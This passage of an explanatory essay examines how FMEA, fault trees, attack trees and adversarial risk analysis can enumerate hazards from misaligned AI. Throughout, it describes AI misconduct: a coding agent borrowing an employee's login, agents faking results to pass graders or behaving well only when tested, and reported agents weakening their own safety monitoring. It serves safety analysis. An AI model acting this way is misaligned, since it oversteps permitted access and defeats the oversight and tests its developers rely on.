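Two of their results come closer to advance warning. When they compared activations using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation had risen most, and an analyst could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which tests still found no misalignment. Developers could use such signals to notice that training is going wrong. But the signals appear only once training has begun to change the model, and to watch a particular feature, developers need to know which one matters.

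Anthropic's persona vectors begin with a trait that someone names. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from two groups, one that shows the trait and one that does not, and subtracts the averages:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding the vector v to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also monitor how far the activations point along v. This method works even if the model has never misbehaved, but somebody has to think of the trait first.

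Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, also extracted directions before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf ran a model with 14 billion weights on the same answers twice, with an instruction that described the speaker first as reckless and then as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that were largely the same across four unrelated subjects. Bad fine-tuning then made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero, whereas blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the model without the bad fine-tuning made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data, so the directions may carry more than misalignment. The experiment covers only one model.

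Nadaf found the directions before this model misbehaved, but chose the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers after other researchers had discovered emergent misalignment. Recklessness is a common enough vice that an analyst might list it without knowing of that discovery, and Anthropic found roughly this trait in Mythos 5. A list of vices, each with its own direction, could therefore add some rows to an FMEA. The rows would not specify the situations in which each trait does harm, and the FMEA would have no row for a vice that nobody had named.

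### Whether a misaligned network must contain a failed part

Suppose future tools produce a complete and stable list of features. There is an argument that FMEA could still miss a misaligned disposition:

1. A failure mode is a departure from a part's function.
2. A feature inside a trained network has no specified function.
3. A misaligned disposition may be the network doing exactly what training rewarded.
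4. So a misaligned network need not contain a failed part, and FMEA may have nothing to list.

Premise 1 is FMEA's definition of a failure mode. If an analyst dropped it and listed every feature whose activity might do harm, the list would contain nearly everything, because almost any useful ability could do harm somewhere. The list would also not separate dangerous uses of a feature from ordinary ones. The toxic persona feature, for example, presumably also helps a model write convincing villains.

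Premise 2 is less secure. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), networks "aren't built; they're grown", and researchers typically do not know how a network performs a task. Unlike the valve, the toxic persona has no written specification. The heart has none either, yet doctors know many ways in which hearts fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes how the ancient physician Galen explained each part of the body by what it does for the whole organism. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that natural selection had no more reason than gradient descent to produce structures that people can understand, yet biologists have worked many of them out.

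Interpretability researchers already assign functions to a network's components from outside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes how they examine what activates a component and what happens after it activates. They also disable components, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares with the study of brain damage. If one ability disappears and the others remain, the component probably served that ability.

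This can mislead. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a small model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. This suggested that the neurons held knowledge about capitals, but the preference hardly changed when Yavuz replaced their values with values from questions about other capitals. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular city. With checks like this one, assigning functions from outside seems workable, so premise 2 alone does not rule out FMEA.

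It is harder to decide which of a part's effects is its function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. A common answer in biology is that a part's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. The equivalent for a feature is the effect for which training kept it, which is lowering the loss or raising the score. By that standard, the toxic persona is working correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that bad fine-tuning strengthens such personas because they make the bad answers in the data more likely, which lowers the loss.

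A part's function can also be defined as what it contributes to some ability of the whole. If the analyst chooses "behaving as the developer intends" as that ability, a feature for recklessness counts as a fault, much as a tumour does for a doctor. But doctors can recognise a tumour because they know fairly well what healthy tissue looks like. For the coding agent, the analyst would have to judge faults against the same incomplete specification that made the whole-model entry useless.

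Premise 3 is true of some misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with graders that rewarded wrong answers. Most of the models ended up scoring as high as the grader allowed, and they became more misaligned during training. The premise fits the wider misbehaviour less well, because the training did not reward malicious answers to unrelated questions. Those answers were a side effect of rewarding wrong ones, but a side effect can occur without any part having broken.

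In some cases a part may have failed. Vetter and colleagues found that bad fine-tuning also suppresses features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. If one of these normally leads the model to refuse harmful requests, it resembles the valve, because it has a protective function, researchers can test whether it activates when it should, and an analyst could list "does not activate" as a failure mode in advance. The argument therefore shows only that a misaligned network need not contain a failed part, and an FMEA of protective features might be worth trying. It would help with the borrowed login only if training had given the agent a feature that marks other people's logins as off limits, since otherwise there would be no part to list in the first column.

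## Fault trees: working back from the harm

An analyst building a fault tree starts from one harmful event, rather than a list of parts, and works back to whatever could cause it, which may or may not be a broken component. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, describe the entries in a tree as events or conditions. "The agent is willing to use an employee's login" is a condition, so an analyst can include it without finding a failed part in the network. This removes the obstacle that FMEA ran into, but somebody still has to think of the condition, and working backwards may or may not help with that.

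### Gates, cut sets and probabilities

Engineers call the harm at the top of the tree the top event. The analyst writes its immediate causes below it and joins them with a gate. An AND gate means the event above needs all of its inputs, and an OR gate means any one input is enough. The analyst then explains each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events, which are simple enough to estimate directly.

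Suppose the factory tank also has an alarm bell that tells a worker to switch off the pump. The bell and the valve both depend on the same level sensor. Acid overflows only if the valve stays open AND the bell stays silent. The valve stays open if it has jammed (V) OR the sensor has failed (S). The bell stays silent if it has broken (B) OR the sensor has failed (S). With + for OR and · for AND:

overflow = (V + S) · (B + S) = S + V · B

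The right-hand side is shorter because a failed sensor causes an overflow whatever state the valve and bell are in. This shorter form gives the tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the top event. This tree has two: the sensor failing on its own, and the valve jamming while the bell is broken. The first shows that a sensor failure defeats both of the tank's safeguards, which seem separate. The second is a combination that an FMEA could easily miss because it takes faults one at a time.

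If the basic events are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × …

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose the valve has jammed 1 time in 100, the bell has broken 1 time in 50 and the sensor has failed 1 time in 1,000 (invented figures). The valve and bell together contribute 1 in 5,000, and the total is about 1.2 in 1,000. Most of that comes from the sensor, so the factory should deal with it first. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends using minimal cut sets in this way to decide which scenarios to quantify and reduce first.

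### A missing input in the coding agent's tree

The developer's argument for the coding agent makes a very small tree. The top event is serious harm through misaligned behaviour. Below it is an AND gate with three inputs: the agent has a conflicting goal, the tests miss it, and oversight fails. The only minimal cut set contains all three. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if they are independent, which is often doubtful for safeguards on an AI model.

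An agent that borrows a login to finish a job can do harm without any conflicting goal, so the tree needs an OR gate at the top:

- Serious harm through misaligned behaviour (OR: either branch is enough)
  - Harm from a conflicting goal (AND: needs all three)
    - The agent has a conflicting goal
    - The tests miss it
    - Oversight fails
  - Harm from finishing a task at any cost (AND: needs all three)
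    - The agent is willing to get round a restriction
    - A job leaves it no permitted way to finish
    - Oversight fails

The developer's tree lacks the second branch. In the OR formula, leaving out an input has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, so the total is the same as if the developer had proved that the second branch could never happen. The developer therefore cannot find the gap by checking the arithmetic. Software that works out the cut sets cannot find it either, because it processes only the events entered in the tree.

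Leaving out an input under an AND gate is less serious than leaving one out under an OR gate. If the harm also required network access and the developer forgot to include it, the estimate would be too high, whereas an omission under an OR gate can only make the estimate too low.

A partial remedy is to split an event by a yes-or-no question. If the question is whether the agent has a conflicting goal, every case of serious harm falls under one branch or the other. At first the "no" branch contains only its own label, "serious harm without a conflicting goal". That is vague, but less so than the FMEA entry for the whole agent, because it leaves out everything the developer has already examined. It also prompts the analyst to ask how an agent that wants what the developer wants could still do serious harm. Someone who thought about that for an afternoon might well arrive at the borrowed login.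 The same check would expose the gap in the DeepMind case, whose argument covered only scheming. The analyst still has to choose a useful question to split on and fill in the branch.

### ASI-PATH

In a 2017 journal article, Barrett and Baum made an early attempt to apply fault trees to misaligned AI. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers one family of scenarios, in which people build a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself until it becomes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The ASI then gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe.

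The catastrophe is the top event. It requires an ASI with that advantage AND unsafe actions by the ASI. In the third layer of the tree, these two requirements become six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Someone creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
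- Nothing deters the ASI from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of the six would therefore prevent the catastrophe. Lower down, the tree includes alternatives. For example, a seed AI might have a new design or emulate a human brain, which would require scanning the brain AND translating it into digital form AND simulating it.

The branch on human attempts to make the AI's goals safe comes closest to breaking down how alignment can fail. Barrett and Baum divide these attempts into three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training the AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, and anything else. They list five ways each can fail: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else happens. Each failure can occur before or during self-improvement, so the branch has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 bottom nodes.

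These 30 entries are closer to prompts than to routes. One amounts to "an adversary interferes with training during self-improvement", which might lead an analyst to consider a rogue team member for the first time. But Barrett and Baum comment individually on only two of the 30, and 14 have "other" as their line of thinking, their type of failure or both. The rest of the tree also has "other" entries, such as "other seed AI" and "other novel design".

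An "other" node makes an OR gate logically complete and lets an analyst give unknown routes a probability above zero, which is more honest than leaving them out. However, that probability would be a guess, and no one can design a test for a route that hasn't been specified.

A disposition acquired in training would probably end up in one of these nodes. Barrett and Baum illustrate theory failure with designers who choose a goal that turns out to be unsafe, such as playing chess well, which an ASI might pursue by hoarding the world's resources. Their examples of implementation failure are a coding error and a hardware glitch. Both categories suit a goal that somebody chooses and builds in, so a tendency that nobody chose fits poorly in either. Yet the idea was already around in 2016. When discussing the training approach, Barrett and Baum mention critics who feared that designers would wrongly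 expect an AI's goals to stay safe outside its training environment, but their fault tree has no separate node for this.

ASI-PATH took the structure of its tree from published literature, and the seed-AI branch draws heavily on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It therefore arranged known routes rather than finding new ones. Its more original result is about how the routes combine, because anyone who draws a fault tree has to choose a gate at every join.

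In a second version of the goal-safety branch, Barrett and Baum listed four kinds of measure that designers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to training, and others. They could not tell whether one of these would be enough or an AI would need all four, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". They gave the same label to the gate one level up, which joins measures taken before self-improvement with those taken during it.

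This uncertainty can matter more than any of the individual estimates. Suppose each of the four measures has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others. The probability of overall failure is 1 in 10,000 if any one measure would be enough, because all four have to fail, but 34% if all four are needed, because a single failure is enough. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each possible arrangement of gates, though they put no numbers on any part of the model because so many quantities were highly uncertain. Their prose description of containment is also inconsistent. One sentence says that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" containment of the finished ASI fails, and the next restates this with "and".

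A developer who argues in prose can leave such a question open without noticing. In the running example, multiplying the three factors assumes that any one of the subclaims, if true, would prevent harm from a conflicting goal. Drawing the tree forces the developer to state that assumption, so a reviewer can dispute it.

### Risk modelling in 2025 and 2026

Fault trees took decades to become established in other industries. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, date the first large-scale application to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. At NASA, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. This so discouraged the agency, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), that it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

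Progress in applying fault trees to AI has also been slow. A 2025 survey by Touzet and colleagues still used ASI-PATH as its example of a traditional method applied to a particular AI risk. They also sketch a small tree of their own, whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its causes are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to detect them OR targeted delivery OR amplification by recommendation algorithms. All four causes are familiar, and without brackets it is unclear which of them must occur together.

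Touzet and colleagues argue more persuasively for using such methods alongside safety cases. A safety case's author looks for the minimum evidence needed to argue credibly that a system is safe, so a convincing case can leave failure paths unexamined. They want developers to map failure paths separately and use the results as evidence in the safety case. This would help find missing branches only if the people mapping them thought of routes that the safety case's author had not.

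The SaferAI members of that group also tried a working version. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use a process "akin to Fault Tree Analysis" to estimate how much AI adds to existing dangers. They hope to extend it to loss of control, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks by people who use AI. They start by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possibilities. They then cut these to a small set, mainly by asking which are plausible and which have happened before, but deliberately include a few novel elements. For each remaining scenario, they work back from the harm until they have broken it into steps that an expert can estimate.

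Cybercrime has a long record, so past cases are a sensible guide to which branches to keep. Using past cases in the same way for misaligned behaviour would tend to discard the routes that a search for missing branches is meant to find, because many of them have no precedent.

Murray and colleagues also point out that a more detailed tree may cover less than a vague one. An expert who estimates the chance that "oversight fails" can allow for kinds of failure that nobody has listed. If the analyst replaces this event with "the monitor misses the action" OR "the human reviewer approves it", the tree no longer covers an alert that goes to an inbox nobody reads. They avoid splitting a step when choosing the pieces would introduce more error than estimating the step as a whole.

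They also tested their review process by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test covered only one reviewer and one subject, and only whether reviewers notice bad numbers. To test for coverage, they could delete a branch and see whether reviewers notice that it is gone.

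Chin (2025) also begins with known dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control. The maps may well help people see where to intervene, but Chin chose the six risks before mapping them, from those commonly discussed in the literature.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) put more effort into searching for hazards. Probabilistic risk assessment is the wider practice, common in nuclear power, of tracing accident sequences and estimating how likely and how severe they are. The team considers it impossible to list every way AI could cause harm. They also argue that fault trees of component failures can fall short, because AI systems do not divide easily into parts and can develop ways of failing that their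 designers never anticipated. They keep fault trees as one technique among several and use a taxonomy to sample the possible hazards. The taxonomy's four main headings are the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (what its configuration and surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect.

The assessor works through the entries with set exercises. In one, they imagine a single entry at its highest plausible level while the others stay fixed, and consider what new harm becomes possible. In another, they consider harms caused by a system's strengths, its weaknesses, or the two combined.

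The exercise on competence and incompetence comes closer to the coding agent's missing branch than anything in the trees. It asks a simple question about a system's strengths and weaknesses, without using gates or cut sets. Wisakanto and colleagues use it to describe a system that reasons and plans well but is poor at understanding side effects and following safety guidelines, and so carries out an unsafe plan competently. This description fits the agent with the borrowed login fairly well. It also resembles the Mythos 5 break-in, which Anthropic disclosed more than a year later, although the paper does not anticipate a model explaining away evidence that its surroundings are real.

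There is little evidence for the method as a whole. None of its four main headings is specifically about what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, knows or has access to. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors may focus on the examples supplied and overlook more unusual risks. Their spreadsheet tool was still in initial user testing when they described it, so it is not yet clear how many hazards it would help assessors find that they would otherwise miss.

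Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus, as of September 2026, on whether to model a given AI risk with fault trees, Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others) or some other structure. There are also no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Analysts of cyberattacks can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but there is no equivalent for loss of control.

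Many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on risk, as one would expect when OR gates are missing inputs. Jackson and colleagues think a lower bound is still useful for comparing remedies or identifying the main pathways. But a developer who wants to show that risk is below some threshold needs an upper bound.

The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field should build several models of the same risk and compare them. Jackson and colleagues argue that if models with different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates should rise. This reasoning holds for errors that differ from one model to the next. But if the modellers all took their scenarios from the same literature, their trees may all lack the same branch, and their estimates will then be similar but too low.

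## Fault trees when the model works against the safeguards

The arithmetic of a fault tree depends on two assumptions about the basic events. The first is that they are independent, so one event does not make another more likely, apart from shared causes that appear in the tree, such as the factory tank's level sensor. The second is that their probabilities are fixed, so repairing one part of the system does not change the probabilities for the other parts. Both assumptions are reasonable for pumps and valves, but a trained model can violate one or both, depending on what has gone wrong with it.

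### Three kinds of failing element

A valve's chance of jamming does not depend on the safeguards around it. Fitting an alarm does not speed up corrosion, and the valve is no more likely to jam on a day when the alarm is broken.

A selected tendency is one that training strengthened because it scored well despite a safeguard. The coding agent that writes expected answers into its code has such a tendency, because the faked results got past a grader meant to reward working code. The agent need not intend this. Selection alone can produce it, just as a course of antibiotics leaves mostly resistant bacteria.

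A strategic agent takes the safeguards into account when choosing how to act. It might behave well because it believes it is being tested, or attempt something harmful only where it expects to succeed. If it came to believe that the safeguards had changed, its behaviour would change too. An agent with a tendency selected by training would usually keep behaving the same way until the developer retrained it.

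| Failing element | Example | Do the safeguards fail independently? | Do the other probabilities stay fixed when a safeguard changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent fault | A valve jams | Yes, apart from shared causes in the tree | Yes |
| Selected tendency | The agent fakes results that its grader accepts | No, if the tests resemble the grader | Mostly, until the next round of training |
| Strategic agent | The agent behaves well because it is under test | No | No |

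Developers can find it hard to tell which kind they are dealing with. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had considered whether to preserve safety monitoring during coding jobs and had then weakened it. The company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence. It was still trying to determine whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Better tests should reveal the problem if the agents were merely overzealous, but the results of those tests would also be suspect if the agents were evading monitoring.

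### One cause that defeats several safeguards

The running example's risk of 0.001 came from putting the conflicting goal, the missed tests and the failed oversight at 0.1 each, as if they were independent. Now suppose that an agent with a conflicting goal also behaves well when tested. The tests might then miss the goal 80% of the time, and oversight might fail half the time, since an agent that is careful under test may be careful under monitoring too:

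0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04

The risk is forty times higher, although a conflicting goal is no more likely than before. The developer's chain of conditional probabilities has the right form, because its second and third factors describe how the safeguards perform on an agent that has such a goal. But the figures are wrong. A developer might plant conflicting goals in ten trial models, find nine of them and put the chance that the tests miss such a goal at 0.1. That figure applies only to goals that are as easy to find as the planted ones.

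Engineers have long worried about common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. The nuclear industry led research on them, and the 1975 reactor study gave the first guideline on modelling them.

Many common causes are mundane. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* mentions vibration, temperature, contaminants and improper maintenance. Since nobody can list them all, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which attributes a share β of each component's failures to common causes and the remaining 1 − β to faults of its own. If two safeguards each fail with probability q, then approximately

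P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two safeguards each fail with probability q = 0.1, and a fraction β = 0.1 of each one's failures come from a shared cause, both fail about 1.8% of the time, instead of the 1% expected if they failed independently. Analysts can estimate β from a checklist about the system's design and operation, without identifying any particular common cause. This should help when the tree may be missing branches, because the estimate includes some probability of failure from causes that are not in the tree.

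But the beta-factor model cannot correct the estimate for the coding agent. Even if every failure had a common cause (β = 1), the tests and oversight would fail together only 10% of the time, and the probability of harm would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, a quarter of the figure above. The beta-factor model divides up a failure rate that the analyst already knows. Here that rate is wrong, because an agent with the goal that the tests should reveal also behaves in ways that hide it.

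A fault tree can represent this if the analyst adds an event such as "agent behaves well when checked" and connects it to both safeguards, just as the sensor connects to the valve and the bell. If that event is enough to defeat both safeguards, the tree gains a minimal cut set of two events, the conflicting goal and the good behaviour under checks. Bayesian networks can also represent these conditional links, and Jackson and colleagues note that analysts can update them with results from tests and real incidents. But the calculations become harder as the network grows, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated probabilities.

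Realistic failure rates would have to come from agents that have conflicting goals but behave well when tested. Developers can deliberately make a few such agents, and Anthropic's bug-planting model was something like one. But one case is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and such experiments cover only the kinds of hidden behaviour that developers thought to build in.

Training can make safeguards fail together even when the agent has no conflicting goal. Suppose that early in training the coding agent takes a shortcut in 1,000 attempts, and the grader catches 900 of them. Those 900 score zero and the other 100 get full marks, so gradient descent strengthens whatever produced the 100. By the end of training, the grader cannot detect most of the remaining shortcuts. If the developer then tests the agent with a similar grader before release, expecting to catch nine shortcuts in ten, that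 grader may catch almost none.

Something similar happened to OpenAI in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too eager to agree with people. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on user feedback. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users who had tried the model responded well. It later said that the testers had noticed a problem that its other evaluations had missed. User approval had helped both to train the model and to clear it for release, so the release check was likely to share the weaknesses of the training reward.

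The expert testers noticed the problem because they judged the model differently. Adding a new kind of check is a sensible response to a selected tendency, since the tendency does not adapt to the check unless the developer trains against the check. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access. This procedure would be less reassuring for a strategic agent, which might pass the new tests for the same reason it passed the old ones.

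### Choosing among routes

Suppose the coding agent could do harm by three routes, and an attempt succeeds with probability 0.01 on one, 0.02 on another and 0.2 on the third. An indifferent fault that is equally likely to strike at each has an average success rate of

(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.2) / 3 ≈ 0.077

If the developer closes the middle route, the average falls slightly, to 0.07. This doesn't affect a strategic agent that wants to succeed, because it would take the 0.2 route either way. Closing the 0.2 route instead would be far more useful, since it would reduce the average to 0.01 and the strategic agent's chance of success to 0.02.

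An agent that simply keeps trying can come close to the strategic agent's result without choosing anything. If it tries all three routes, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22

Closing the middle route reduces this only to 0.21. An over-persistent agent with benign intent can therefore be nearly as hard to contain as one that deliberately picks the weakest point.

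A strategic agent also changes how much a missing branch matters. If the developer has missed a fourth route that succeeds with probability 0.1, an agent that knows all four still chooses the 0.2 route, and the developer's estimate of 0.2 is still correct. If the missed route succeeds with probability 0.5, the agent takes it every time, and the estimate is far too low.

Computer security uses attack trees to model opponents who choose how to act. *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* traces such diagrams back to the threat logic trees that Weiss introduced in 1991. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) described a version with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath, joined by AND and OR as in a fault tree. The arithmetic differs from a fault tree's if the analyst assigns a cost to each step. The cost of an AND node is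 the sum of its children's costs, because the attacker has to do everything under it, and the cost of an OR node is that of its cheapest child.

In Schneier's illustrative figures for opening a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the bribe to $80,000, the attacker can instead spend $60,000 on hiring thugs to threaten that person. A fault tree with fixed probabilities would overstate the benefit of the pay rise because it would not account for this switch.

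Drawing the whole tree can also reveal that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Users of PGP, a program for encrypting email, worried about how long their encryption keys should be. Schneier's tree for PGP showed that key length hardly mattered, since an attacker could more easily record what the user typed. *Robotic systems in internet of things* describes attack-defence trees, which add the defender's measures that ordinary attack trees leave out.

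To use such a tree, the analyst has to know something about the attacker. Schneier mentions skill, access, money and aversion to risk. A developer can measure much of what a model can do and decide what it can access. It is much harder to find out whether the model has a goal that conflicts with the developer's, let alone what risks it would accept for that goal.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

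Risk analysts argued about much the same problem after the attacks of September 2001, when the US government wanted to know which terrorist threats to prepare for. Its national laboratories proposed using the nuclear industry's method, probabilistic risk assessment. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used it to assess 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The assessment used event trees, which work forwards from an initial event through its possible consequences. DHS treated each decision by the terrorists as a matter of chance, with probabilities supplied by experts.

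The National Research Council, which advised the government on science, published a critical review in 2008. Its committee found mathematical errors and a more basic flaw in how the assessment handled an intelligent adversary's choices. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing some course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised DHS to correct the problems before basing decisions on the assessment.

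*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) describes two ways to model terrorists' decisions, either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices the attackers make. Ezell and colleagues defended the first in 2010, arguing that every probability is conditional on what the assessor knows and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or engineered systems in this respect.

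Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with small examples. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero. In another example, an attacker who has no idea what will work picks whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

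An AI developer's estimates could be self-defeating in a similar way, because developers publish their safety arguments and later models may train on them. That would matter only if such a model were strategic.

Another example concerns what the attacker knows. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people if nobody has prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends preparing heavily for B. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work, and switch if it won't. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

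| What the attacker can find out first | Prepare heavily for B | Prepare lightly for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender does not know which row applies, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here is preparing lightly for both. However, this choice doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can learn nothing.

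Brown and Cox also criticise the DHS formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the consequences. A patient attacker waits for a good opportunity, so the probability of success depends on how the attacker decides when to attack. The same problem could affect Anthropic's separate estimates of attempt and success. Suppose a model would attempt harm on only one day in a hundred, and an attempt on a typical day would succeed 5% of the time. Multiplying these gives a probability of harm of 0.0005 per day. If the model attempts harm only on days when it would succeed 90% of the time, the true probability is 0.009, 18 times higher.

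Records of past attacks can also mislead when they combine attackers of different skill. In Brown and Cox's invented data, type B attacks succeeded about twice as often as type A attacks within each group of attackers (91% against 50% for elite attackers, and 10% against 5% for ordinary ones). Yet type A had the higher overall success rate, 46% against 11%, because elite attackers had mostly used A and ordinary attackers had mostly used B. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and pushes attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed. A developer who pools the results of safety exercises from weaker and stronger models could misjudge its safeguards in the same way.

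Ezell answered that analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work on problems of realistic size. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge that only the terrorists have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about the logic, but Ezell's point about scale was also fair. The National Research Council had said that nobody yet knew how long one of its own proposed alternatives would take to compute for large problems.

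The comparison with AI is imperfect. Nobody doubted that al-Qaeda existed or meant harm, whereas people who debate alignment disagree partly about whether the model has a conflicting goal at all. Treating every model as a determined enemy could lead a developer to neglect ordinary faults. Unlike counterterrorism analysts, developers can also run the same model thousands of times in copies of the same situation. They can learn a lot this way about indifferent faults and selected tendencies, but less about an agent that behaves differently when it believes it is being tested.

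### What the repairs require

The National Research Council's chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out three ways to model an adversary who chooses. The simplest keeps most of the event tree but replaces each terrorist decision with whichever option does the most expected damage. Another uses game theory, the mathematics of how opponents respond to each other's choices. The third has three stages: the defender invests in some set of defences d, the attacker sees them and picks an attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with measures m that the earlier investment made possible. The defender looks for

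min over d of max over a of [ damage(d, a) − max over m of mitigation(d, a, m) ]

The defender chooses the defences that leave the least damage after the attacker makes the most harmful choice available. The chapter assumes that the attacker wants to maximise exactly what the defender wants to minimise, and notes that the defender does better than predicted if the attacker wants something else. This is useful for alignment because a misaligned model might do harm only as a side effect of some other aim, and the worst-case figure would still be an upper limit on the damage.

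But the limit covers only the attacks that the analyst has entered as possible values of a. If the list omits an effective attack, the real damage could exceed the supposed maximum. The other repairs also depend on a list. The analyst cannot enter conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network without knowing which behaviours might defeat several safeguards together, or find the worst case among a strategic agent's routes without knowing the routes. Later work called adversarial risk analysis drops the usual game-theory assumption that both sides know the same basic facts about the contest. As *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* notes, the recurrent problem for decision analysis is judging how likely other people's actions are, and even that requires some idea of what the actions might be.

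These repairs improve the calculation once a list of hazards exists, but they cannot replace hazard enumeration, which was supposed to provide that list. Gutfraind and Bier argue that probabilistic analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt, because it requires an exhaustive list of what can go wrong. Borrowing a list from cybersecurity would help only partly, since Jackson and colleagues point out that its frameworks were made for human attackers and do not allow for an AI system that acts on its own.

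One way to find more attacks is to ask people to play the adversary. The National Research Council recommends this as a fairly cheap way for decision-makers to learn what they have overlooked, though it does not directly help them choose between defences. Schneier suggests giving the tree to someone else to add attacks, and repeating this for months if necessary. Even then, he writes, "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack".

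Other defences work without a complete list of routes. Gutfraind and Bier advise developers to treat language models as potential adversaries and to use general protections, such as leaving fewer openings to attack and putting barriers between users and sensitive data. Brown and Cox would shift effort from guessing where terrorists will strike to making infrastructure better able to withstand and recover from disruption. The developer of the coding agent could follow this advice by cutting the agent off from the internet, which would close some routes that nobody had thought of. The agent would still need access to the company's code to do its job, and the developer would again need a list of routes to estimate how much harm the agent could do with that access.

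## STPA: harmful control without a failed part

An analyst who uses STPA starts with the people and machines that control a system, rather than with parts or events, and looks for harmful commands. The method looks promising for the coding agent, which borrowed a login even though nothing had broken.

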